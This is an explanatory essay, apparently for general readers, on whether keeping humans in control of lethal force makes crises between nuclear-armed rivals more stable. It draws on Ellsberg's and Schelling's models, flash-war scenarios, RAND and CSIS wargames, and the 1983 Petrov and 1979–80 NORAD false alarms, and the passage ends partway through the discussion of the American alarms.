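# Human control over lethal force and crisis stability between nuclear-armed rivals

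## What crisis stability and human control mean, and how the argument joins them

Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are also investing in military artificial intelligence, which could speed up decisions and produce weapons that need less supervision. Many governments and scholars have responded that people should keep control of decisions to use lethal force. They argue this partly on humanitarian grounds and partly because they think a confrontation between two nuclear-armed rivals is less likely to run out of control if people decide when to shoot. The nuclear argument combines a Cold War theory of how unwanted wars start with a much newer debate about autonomous weapons, and its terms come from both.

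### Crisis stability

A crisis between nuclear-armed rivals is stable when neither side gains by striking first or fears that it must, so that war comes only if someone deliberately chooses it. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, the nuclear policy analyst Acton (2013) credits the American economist Thomas Schelling with the first long statement of the idea, in 1960. Under Acton's own, narrow definition, a crisis is stable when neither side has, or perceives, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. Perception matters because a government that wrongly believes an attack on its missiles is minutes away feels the same pressure as one that is right. Acton thinks a frightened government is more likely to fire a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to try to destroy the opponent's whole arsenal.

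Cold War analysts mostly studied the part of the problem they could calculate, such as the hardness of missile silos and the accuracy of the missiles aimed at them. Acton calls this part first-strike stability and treats it as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability. Panic, bad advice, misperception and poor communication can also push a government to pre-empt (attack first because it expects an attack). Human control over weapons bears mainly on these factors, which nobody has managed to include in a missile-exchange model.

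Strategic stability is a broader term than crisis stability, for the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no incentive to start a nuclear war. Acton reports three usages that the US arms-control official Edward Warner distinguished. In the narrowest, states have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. In a wider one, nuclear-armed states do not fight each other at all, and in the widest they enjoy peaceful and harmonious relations. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) adopts the narrowest usage, which divides strategic stability into crisis stability and arms race stability. Acton points out that fear of a first strike undermines both, since it can lead a government to fire or disperse its missiles within minutes or days and to build more over years.

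Crisis stability differs from peace. The political scientist Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, allows for war in a stable situation, provided that a government fights because it sees a challenge to its core interests and not because it fears that its rival will strike first. Two rivals could fight over a border for weeks in a stable crisis if neither doubted that its nuclear forces would survive. Peace could also be unstable if a single false alarm might start a nuclear war.

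Governments do not always want as much stability as possible. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 historical essay, describes Schelling's advice to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961 that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should choose targets for the risk they conveyed to Moscow, not for their military value. Schelling explained why mutual fear is dangerous, but he also taught governments how to exploit it. A government that tries to exploit that fear may see some use in appearing not quite in control.

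### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Most accounts of nuclear war between rivals start with a smaller conflict. Writing in 2025 for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Chernavskikh and Palayer define nuclear escalation as a conventional conflict growing past a threshold that at least one side considers critical and ending in the use of nuclear weapons. They distinguish three ways this can happen.

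Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. A government facing defeat in a conventional war might fire a nuclear weapon to halt the enemy's offensive. Inadvertent escalation also begins with a deliberate act, but the state that takes it does not expect the other side to treat it as crossing a threshold. An air force might bomb a radar to clear a path for its aircraft, unaware that the enemy also relies on it to watch for nuclear attack. Accidental escalation follows from a mistake, a malfunction or an unauthorised act, such as a faulty warning signal, a stray missile or an officer firing without orders.

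Pre-emption is hard to place in these categories. A leader who pre-empts escalates deliberately, but would have preferred peace and may be acting out of fear caused by a malfunction or a misread manoeuvre. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, objects to worries about unintended war on the historical grounds that truly inadvertent wars are rare and few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is evidence against the idea that machines could by themselves start wars that governments did not want. It does much less to answer concerns about crisis instability, because leaders authorise pre-emptive wars.

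### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked how two rational governments that don't want war could frighten each other into one. The argument reappears in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), where it opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because the other seems about to, and the burglar may also shoot because he suspects that the householder expects him to.

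Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, gave this pressure a number. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, compares two options, waiting and striking. Let P be the value that a government places on peace, F the value of striking first, and S the value of being struck first, with P the best outcome and S the worst. Let q be the government's estimate of the probability that the other side will attack. Striking yields F. Waiting yields P if no attack comes and S if one does, so waiting is worth (1 − q)P + qS on average. The government does better to strike when

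F > (1 − q)P + qS, which rearranges to q > (P − F)/(P − S).

Ellsberg called the right-hand side the "critical risk". If P is 0, F is −60 and S is −100, the critical risk is 60/100, or 60%, and the government will wait as long as it thinks the probability of an attack is lower than that. If striking first would be just as disastrous as being struck, so that F and S are both −100, the critical risk rises to 100%. Even a government certain of an attack would then gain nothing by striking first. F approaches S when each side has a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate.

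| Situation | P | F | S | Threshold for pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking first limits the damage | 0 | −60 | −100 | 60% |
| Striking first saves nothing | 0 | −100 | −100 | 100% |
| Striking first limits the damage, and the government is losing a conventional war | −50 | −60 | −100 | 20% |

The last row changes only P. For this government, waiting now means a continuing defeat rather than peace, and it values that defeat at −50. The threshold falls to 10/50, or 20%, although neither side's nuclear forces have changed. Ellsberg listed losses in a limited war, and even the expectation of them, among the shifts that could undo deterrence in this way.

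Schelling modelled two calculating players who each know the chance that the other will attack irrationally or by mistake. He found that their fear of each other either adds nothing to that chance or makes war certain, rather than building until one of them fires. In his worked example, joint restraint is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If each player has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, both still choose restraint and the chance stays at 20%. If the chance for either player passes 50%, both attack.

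The gradual spiral returns when fear changes the odds of a mistake. One way this happens is through nervousness. The householder's finger tightens, the burglar sees it, and both become more likely to shoot. Schelling's other mechanism requires only an imperfect warning system. Such a system can miss a real attack or report a false one, and on a given budget its owners can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A government that grows more afraid will fire on weaker evidence, which raises its chance of attacking on a false alarm. This is rational, but it gives the rival more to fear, and the rival rationally does the same. Ellsberg suggested that this interaction matters most when both sides' critical risks are low.

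Launch on warning is the policy of retaliating before an attack lands, so the decision to retaliate depends entirely on sensor evidence of the attack. Automation can change how much evidence a government requires, who checks it and how long the checking takes, which links the theory of crisis stability to the question of human control.

### In, on and out of the loop

A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area and destroys its target by crashing into it. If a person must approve each attack, the human is in the loop. If the drone attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, the human is on the loop. If nobody does either, the human is out of the loop. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US military uses almost those words, and so does the GGE on LAWS, a United Nations expert group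 on lethal autonomous weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A weapon can therefore be autonomous even with a human on the loop.

These labels describe what people do with a machine as much as what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis, gives the example of the Altius drone. Its maker, the American firm Anduril, markets it as having an operator on the loop, and it can carry out an entire mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, an operator still had to make the final decision on each target. A new procedure could remove the operator from that decision without any visible change to the drone.

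*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026. The doctrine presents human-in-the-loop systems, in which a person initiates each action, as current practice, and systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them as a future development. In response to the report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

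A person in the loop can also have very little control. An operator might have eight seconds to accept or reject a target, no picture of it, and a commander who expects a yes. This is nominal control, in which a person formally approves the action but has no real chance to assess or refuse it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can produce the same result even when the operator has plenty of time. Campaigners and many states ask instead for "meaningful human control", in which the person has the information, time and authority to decide otherwise, though states dispute exactly what it requires. *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, identifies users' understanding of how the system functions as a key component.

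American officials prefer the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control". *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to build each weapon so that the people who command and operate it can apply such judgment when they use force. A commander can exercise this judgment in advance by choosing the weapon, the area and the hour, and may then leave the weapon to find its own targets. The word "appropriate" allows further flexibility. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level varies with the environment in which the weapon operates. An autonomous weapon with nobody in or on the loop can meet this standard, but states disagree about whether it could ever meet a standard of meaningful human control.

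A Senate committee has since introduced a third idea, responsibility. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft defence bill would require commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" as well as appropriate judgement. Responsibility is easier to preserve than control, because a commander can be held responsible afterwards for an attack that nobody had time to stop. But crisis stability depends on whether somebody could have decided otherwise before the weapon struck, so the crisis argument requires something close to meaningful human control.

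### Nuclear launch and conventional force

Most official promises of human control in nuclear policy concern the decision to launch. SIPRI's researchers found that just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use. Klare and Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), explain that in practice this has meant that people verify and analyse information from warning and command systems, deal with technical faults, and make the launch decision. The US government promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Such control covers a handful of decisions by national leaders and the warning information used to make them.

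Control over conventional lethal force covers thousands of decisions that junior officers, drone operators and, increasingly, software make in ordinary fighting. A government could have humans make every nuclear launch decision and still lose control of a crisis because of the conventional weapons it had deployed.

Part of the reason is entanglement, the sharing of equipment between conventional and nuclear forces. SIPRI's examples include US early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander system, whose missiles can carry either kind of warhead. An attack on such a target for conventional reasons can look like counterforce, an attack on the other side's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. Klare and Liang describe how this could happen by accident, if a mechanical failure or a flawed algorithm led an autonomous system to damage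 a nuclear missile launcher. The launcher's owner might accept an apology in a calm period, but with forces on heightened alert could mistake the damage for a limited escalation or the start of a large pre-emptive attack.

The speed of a conventional war also determines how soon leaders face nuclear decisions. Horowitz writes that if machines speed up a conventional war, leaders may fear losing so quickly that they will have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. That fear could tempt them to launch on warning or to pre-delegate, giving a lower commander or a machine advance authority to use force. In Ellsberg's terms, a rapid defeat lowers P, and with it the threshold for pre-emption.

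Horowitz also gives the best reply, which is that even a rapid defeat need not undermine deterrence, because nuclear planners have always assumed they would face a hurried decision amid conventional disaster. This reply is sound where conventional and nuclear forces have separate command systems. But Horowitz concedes that a purely conventional war can put nuclear forces at risk if the two share command systems. Planning for a hurried decision does not remove that danger.

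### The argument in four premises

The argument that human control steadies a nuclear crisis consists of four claims about what happens when people rather than machines decide to use force.

1. **Human decision leaves time to control escalation.** People take longer than machines to choose and approve targets, and the delay gives leaders a chance to see where the fighting is heading, talk to each other and stop.
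2. **Human decision catches machine errors.** A person who doubts a sensor reading or a target identification can hold fire before the error becomes an attack.
3. **Human decision is more restrained.** People hesitate to kill and to risk catastrophe in circumstances where software would carry on.
4. **Human decision lets each side read the other's intentions.** An attack that a person ordered is evidence of what that person's government wants, whereas an attack that software selected may be evidence of nothing.

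If all four are true, a crisis in which people make these decisions should be less likely to end in a war neither government wanted.

In the threshold model, the four premises would affect either q, the probability of attack, or a government's estimate of it. Time lets a government revise its estimate before acting on it. Error-catching stops false alarms from inflating the estimate, and legible intentions make it more accurate. Restraint lowers q itself. None of the four changes the gap between F and S, which depends on the weapons each side has and how well they would survive. Human control therefore doesn't remove the temptation to strike first where a first strike would disarm the enemy.

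Each premise is an empirical claim that could be false, and one can fail while the others hold. For example, people might be no more restrained than machines but still be better at spotting a false alarm. All four premises assume that the person has real rather than nominal control, and the fourth also assumes that the enemy knows a person decided. There is little direct evidence. Horowitz finds that AI has entered nuclear forces too recently to settle the matter empirically, and that there are logical arguments on both sides. Tests of the premises therefore have to rely on related cases, such as past false alarms, experiments on how people work with automated systems, and wargames.

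The humanitarian and legal case for human control is a different argument, although the same people often make both. It concerns how war is conducted, including the protection of civilians and accountability for unlawful killing. ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross on the expert group's draft rules, relates the proposed requirement of human judgement and control to international humanitarian law, which forbids indiscriminate attacks. This case is just as strong in a war between two states without nuclear weapons, where the crisis argument does not apply. Klare and Liang observe that negotiators on autonomous weapons have concentrated on possible violations of the laws of war and have said much less about nuclear risk. A strike can also threaten crisis stability without raising humanitarian or legal concerns. For example, an autonomous drone might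 correctly identify a military radar and destroy it without harming a civilian or breaking any law, but blind a nuclear-armed enemy during a crisis.

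## First premise: human decisions slow a conflict enough to control it

People take seconds to recognise a target and minutes to agree on how to respond, while software can do both in a fraction of a second. Under the first premise, human slowness is useful because it gives leaders time to bring a crisis under control. They lose that time if the fighting moves faster than they can respond, and writers on autonomous weapons call such a conflict a "flash war".

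### How a flash war would unfold

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine a severe political crisis in which both sides think war could break out and their drone swarms are close to each other. A swarm that waits for human approval may not survive the first volley, so each side lets software order its swarm to evade or counter-attack within a split second of detecting an attack.

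The exchange might begin when one swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and a few of its drones fire. The second swarm's software correctly detects an attack and fires back at more targets. The first swarm's software correctly detects that attack and commits the rest of its drones. If each move takes two seconds, the swarms can make thirty in the minute an officer needs to report that something is wrong. Leaders on both sides then hear, accurately, that the enemy has attacked, but they don't hear about the glint. They still have to decide whether to go to war, but they have already lost forces and may be wrong about who started the fighting.

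Altmann and Sauer argue that interactions between programs already get out of control in civilian life. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two vendors' pricing programs were reacting to each other. Sensible rules can produce this kind of escalation. Suppose one vendor always charges 1% less than the second, and the second always charges 25% more than the first. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, and a $100 book passes $23 million after 58 rounds. If the second vendor added 1% instead of 25%, the price would hardly move.

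The same arithmetic applies to weapons. If each swarm answers an attack with a fixed multiple of the force it received, the exchange dies out when the product of the two multiples is less than 1 and grows when it is more than 1. Neither military can calculate that product in advance, because it does not know the other's multiple. Altmann and Sauer point out that rivals also cannot test or train for such an encounter beforehand.

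Automated escalation has physical limits. A missile needs time to reach its target however quickly software decides to fire it, and a swarm eventually runs out of drones. The mechanism is most plausible where forces are already close together, or in cyber and electronic warfare, where no weapon has to travel to its target. It also requires autonomous weapons on both sides, as Altmann and Sauer accept. If one side's weapons fire only when a person approves, the cycle can go no faster than that person decides. Human control on one side is therefore enough to prevent a flash war in the strict sense, although that side's forces may suffer badly while the person decides.

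### The pressure to keep up

That disadvantage is the main reason to expect militaries to remove people from some decisions. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber warfare. But Altmann and Sauer report that Work conceded the United States might have to reconsider if a competitor were more willing to trust machines. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the danger is an arms race in speed, in which militaries automate to keep up even when they are uncomfortable doing so. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since the 1980s. Scharre worries that this narrow area of machine control will expand to cover a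 whole front.

Horowitz doubts that militaries will go so far, because leaders dislike limiting their own options and commanders want weapons that they control and that work. But he is also one of the main theorists of the danger of speed, which he set out in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk summary from the research centre GovAI, distinguishes between the possibility that autonomous weapons will operate faster and the possibility that they will leave people less control over battlefield choices. Speed can cause problems even where people keep control. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business*, Horowitz observes that a country fighting at machine speed may win sooner but also lose sooner.

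Altmann and Sauer describe machines escalating while people look on, whereas Horowitz describes people escalating because they fear how fast they could lose. Haste makes them rely on snap judgements instead of slower reasoning. In the 2020 RAND commentary *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, the researcher Burgess Laird argues that this fear could begin before any fighting. A state that sees its rival deploy autonomous weapons in a crisis might expect a crippling attack and strike first to avoid it.

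Human control affects the two mechanisms differently. It interrupts an exchange between machines, but it may make the fear worse if only one side adopts it, since a military that waits for human approval has more reason to expect a quick defeat by one that does not. Ellsberg's model shows that this expectation makes pre-emption more tempting. The first premise is therefore more likely to hold when both rivals require human approval.

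Leaders can also lose control of a conflict's pace while approving every step. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), open an article with a fictional flash war in which US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

### The comparison with the 2010 stock market crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes, and automated high-frequency trading played an essential part. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania puts the losses at about $1 trillion and sees a close parallel with interacting military systems. Scharre draws the same parallel in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (CNAS, 2018). The crash is good evidence that programs with different owners can together produce an outcome none of the owners wanted, faster than people can intervene.

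Financial markets, unlike wars, have automatic "circuit breakers", which suspended trading during the crash, according to Altmann and Sauer. Regulators afterwards introduced halts for individual shares and, as Defense One (2015) reports, updated the rules for halting the whole market. Such halts depend on an authority that can impose the same rules on every trader, and Altmann and Sauer note that no such authority exists for states. A trading halt also stops everyone at once, whereas a military that pauses alone lets its enemy attack unopposed. RAND's Laird warns that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond to a pause by attacking harder.

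The losses in a flash war would also be harder to reverse. Most share prices recovered that same afternoon, and the exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades. The sinking of a ship is permanent, and the deaths of its crew create a demand for retaliation that outlasts the malfunction. In these respects the comparison understates the danger of a flash war.

In other respects the comparison with the market crash overstates the danger. Trading programs are connected to the same markets, receive the same prices and can act without moving anything, whereas opposing weapons have to detect each other through imperfect sensors and then travel. Markets also trade on about 250 days a year, which gives runaway interactions far more chances to occur. According to Altmann and Sauer, small crashes and interventions happen daily. Regulators have been able to learn from them, but two militaries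 might get no practice before the first serious case. The crash shows that runaway interaction is possible, but not how likely it is between weapons.

Defense One suggests that a person in the loop could serve as a "human circuit breaker" for autonomous systems. This fairly describes the first premise if the person has time to do more than press a button. Unlike a market regulator, who can halt trading for everyone, the person can stop only their own side's systems.

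### What happened in RAND's wargame

Nobody has observed a flash war between states, so researchers have used wargames to study the possibility. The RAND Corporation's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) includes a wargame about whether conflicts would escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with the lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the scenario. China has become the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all four countries have artificial intelligence and autonomous systems.

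The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, published an account of the moves in December 2020:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system, with little effect.
2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, partly as a signal of resolve. China only watched.
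3. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side could see no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent anti-submarine forces. China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard.
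6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets and caused casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

Wong's research team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy only one another without anyone caring. Wong recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

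RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Wong said the machines had escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. The published sequence of moves better supports two other causes. The American players could not make sense of a blockade that an AI had designed, and the Chinese players treated unmanned ships and aircraft as low-stakes targets, although destroying them provoked the United States and Japan into sinking a crewed submarine. The two countries sank it after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. People made that decision, and nothing in the account suggests that machines rushed them.

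Slowness alone does not guarantee control. In 1914, European governments took about five weeks to go from the assassination in Sarajevo to a general war. Delay helps if leaders use it to look for a way out, but in RAND's game the players used at least some of the delay to escalate.

The game also showed a possible disadvantage of keeping humans in control when a rival does not. According to the Sasakawa account, China left many battlefield decisions to AI while its forces at sea still had crews. Japan and the United States left decisions to people and exposed machines to more of the physical risk. RAND judged their arrangement less escalatory, because people could intervene and the loss of a machine created less pressure to retaliate. But it left Japan and the United States reacting to China, which decided when to escalate.

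A later game offered more support for acting alone. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a 2024 exercise by CNAS and the Hoover Institution in which both the United States and China had large uncrewed fleets during a crisis in the South China Sea. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vehicles even if China rejected or broke them. Tom Shugart, a former submarine commander who convened the exercise, argued that the rules would be only a small burden, because the United States would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway. Rules for avoiding collisions are much less restrictive than a rule that a person must approve every shot, so the two games do not really contradict each other.

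RAND called its study exploratory, and it reported on one wargame. Without a matching game in which the same players had no AI, nobody can tell whether AI caused the escalation or whether these players would have fought over the Senkakus regardless. Reviewers writing in War on the Rocks, a defence website, found that small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are the norm in wargaming. According to another article on the same site, a game played once or twice is still useful for finding out how and why players make decisions. RAND's game is therefore useful for suggesting how escalation might happen, but it is a poor basis for estimating how likely escalation is.

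### The 2023 CSIS experiment

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, criticises writers for proposing hypotheses about AI and escalation without testing them. In early 2023, CSIS researchers ran a game as a randomised experiment. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, took the role of Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. Green and Purple both had a second-strike capability. The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups whose briefings differed in one item. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how much it had or how it used it.

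The game had three rounds:

- **Crisis.** Each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were.
- **Limited strike.** Purple hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four of Green's military advisers. Players chose a military response and said which part of Purple's military network they would attack, such as its sensors, communications or weapons.
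- **Wide conventional attack.** Purple struck Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green hit back. Players chose another military response.

In the second and third rounds players also rated the risk that their own response would lead to nuclear escalation.

Knowing about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to the players' strategy in the first round, the parts of the network they attacked or their ratings of nuclear risk. It did make a significant difference to the force they used in the third round, when players who had information about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and those who did not chose harder conventional strikes, which they described as escalating to de-escalate. There was a hint of the same pattern in the first round, when responses in the middle of the escalation scale made up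 60% of choices in the group without the information and 36% in the group with it.

With about 15 players in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. By a standard calculation, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation, so the experiment may have missed moderate effects. The one positive finding could be a false positive, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. At the usual 5% threshold, six independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time if the groups did not really differ.

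The design also limits what the results can show about speed. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment tested only the effect of information about AI. The researchers scripted Purple's moves to grow more aggressive whatever the players did. People made all of Green's choices in turns, so no two automated systems could react to each other. CSIS concluded that AI is not inherently escalatory, but its experiment could not have produced a flash war even if flash wars are likely.

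The wargame is more informative about Horowitz's mechanism, in which speed destabilizes a crisis by making leaders afraid. Experienced officials did not rush to escalate when they learned that a rival had AI, at least before the fighting became serious. Many wanted to slow operations down to make room for diplomacy. Some players who knew about Purple's AI proposed attacking the decision-making layer of its network to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. This supports the premise's assumption that leaders would use extra time to regain control. But attacking a nuclear-armed rival's command network is dangerous, because the rival could mistake it for an attack on its nuclear forces.

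### Whether faster machines can give people more time

The main objection to the first premise is that machines can also give people more time to decide. Horowitz argues that software which recognises a missile launch sooner could give the person who has to respond more time and reduce the pressure to launch hastily on a false warning. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there is a legitimate case for using AI this way, since leaders may have only minutes to decide after an alarm.

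For a government considering launch on warning, the time available is a subtraction:

time to decide = flight time − time to detect and confirm − time to transmit and carry out the order.

Altmann and Sauer give ballistic missile flight times of 10 to 30 minutes, depending on where the missiles are launched. The other figures in this table are invented to show how the sum works.

| Case | Flight time | Detect and confirm | Transmit and carry out | Left to decide |
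|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant rival, slow detection | 25 min | 8 min | 4 min | 13 min |
| Distant rival, fast detection | 25 min | 3 min | 4 min | 18 min |
| Close rival, slow detection | 10 min | 8 min | 4 min | None (2 min short) |
| Close rival, fast detection | 10 min | 3 min | 4 min | 3 min |

Faster detection saves five minutes in both pairs. Against the distant rival, leaders get five more minutes to think, as Horowitz suggests. Against the close rival, slow detection makes launch on warning impossible, so the government has to plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Fast detection gives it three minutes to decide whether to launch before the attack lands, so saving time can create a rushed decision that did not exist before.

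Rivals can also use the time that machines save to act sooner. In conventional fighting, a commander whose sensors detect an enemy aircraft earlier can think for longer or shoot earlier, and a commander who expects the enemy to shoot earlier will be tempted to do the same. This is Scharre's arms race in speed, and it could use up the time the machines saved. Ariga (2026) points out in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* that each automated layer between a sensor in Northeast Asia and the person who decides makes warning faster but also gives an adversary more to attack. A government that fears losing its warning network early in a war has a reason to act while the network still works.

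The effect of faster machines therefore depends on which part of the process they speed up and how governments use the time saved. Faster sensing can support the first premise if a human still makes the decision, but automatic firing undermines it. Even with good sensors, a government has extra time to think only if it is prepared to wait. It could plan to retaliate after an attack has landed, or let its leaders use all the time before impact instead of requiring a decision as soon as the warning is confirmed.

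## Second premise: people catch the errors that machines make

In the flash war that Altmann and Sauer imagine, software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. The Soviet Union's missile-warning system made almost the same mistake in 1983, and the officer on duty did not believe the warning. The second premise generalises from such cases to claim that if a person has to judge a machine's output before anyone acts on it, that person will catch some of the machine's errors. Nuclear warning systems offer the best evidence, because they have produced many false alarms and the details of several are now public.

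### The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites, south of Moscow. The satellites monitored American missile fields, and a computer checked their data for the hot exhaust of a launch. The system had formally entered service only nine months earlier. A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". Within minutes, the system reported four more launches and changed its warning to a missile strike. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview published thirty years later, Petrov recalled that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

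*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what probably happened. The satellite Cosmos 1382 was watching Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana from almost 32,000 km up. Its designers had chosen a grazing view so that the atmosphere would absorb most reflected sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. As one cloud after another did this, the computer counted five missiles.

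Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov also doubted the alert because a surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense year, a real one would not consist of a few missiles, and the new system's reliability was still in question (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). He told the BBC that the alert was also suspiciously strong, since it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks.

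Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that Soviet ground radars showed no attack either, and that Petrov had ten minutes to decide. But according to figures from Forden and colleagues, the radars could provide at most 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. The radars would therefore have shown nothing in the first ten minutes of a real attack, which makes their readings weaker evidence of a false alarm than they seem.

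Petrov telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was not certain, and later put the odds that the alarm was false at 50-50. He had to wait 23 minutes to learn that nothing had landed. Podvig thinks the computer had already sent the alarm up the whole chain of command automatically, so Petrov added a judgement that it was false. Some popular accounts say instead that he kept the alarm from his superiors.

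Several more steps separated that judgement from a Soviet launch:

1. The command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces would assess the alarm.
2. The General Staff would validate it and set up a conference call with the political and military leadership.
3. If the leaders agreed, they would issue a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch.
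4. The General Staff would wait for confirmation of the attack, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders would then decide whether to retaliate.

"Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki (2025) in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. The BBC, by contrast, says that Soviet protocol was to retaliate and that retaliation was almost certain in the climate of 1983. Podvig's account is more persuasive because it sets out the procedure, but it relies on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, with almost no documents. If he is right, Petrov was one of several human checks, and the Soviet plan to absorb an attack before retaliating protected against error even if all of them failed.

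### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike. Software for simulating an attack had somehow fed the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Officers checked with the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, satellite data had not confirmed the attack after six minutes either, and the alert ended.

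One of these alarms nearly reached President Carter. A military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president, the assistant called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

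The June alarm came from a failed chip worth less than 50 cents. NORAD's computer constantly sent other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero, as a test of the line. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), from Podvig's website, reconstructs the night from declassified documents:

- **2:25.** A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, shows 2 missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200.
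- **2:27.** Its duty officer sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- **2:28.** NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything.
- **2:39.** The Pentagon's duty officer, whose own display now shows 200 missiles, convenes a conference of the command centres. NORAD again assesses the information as false a minute later.
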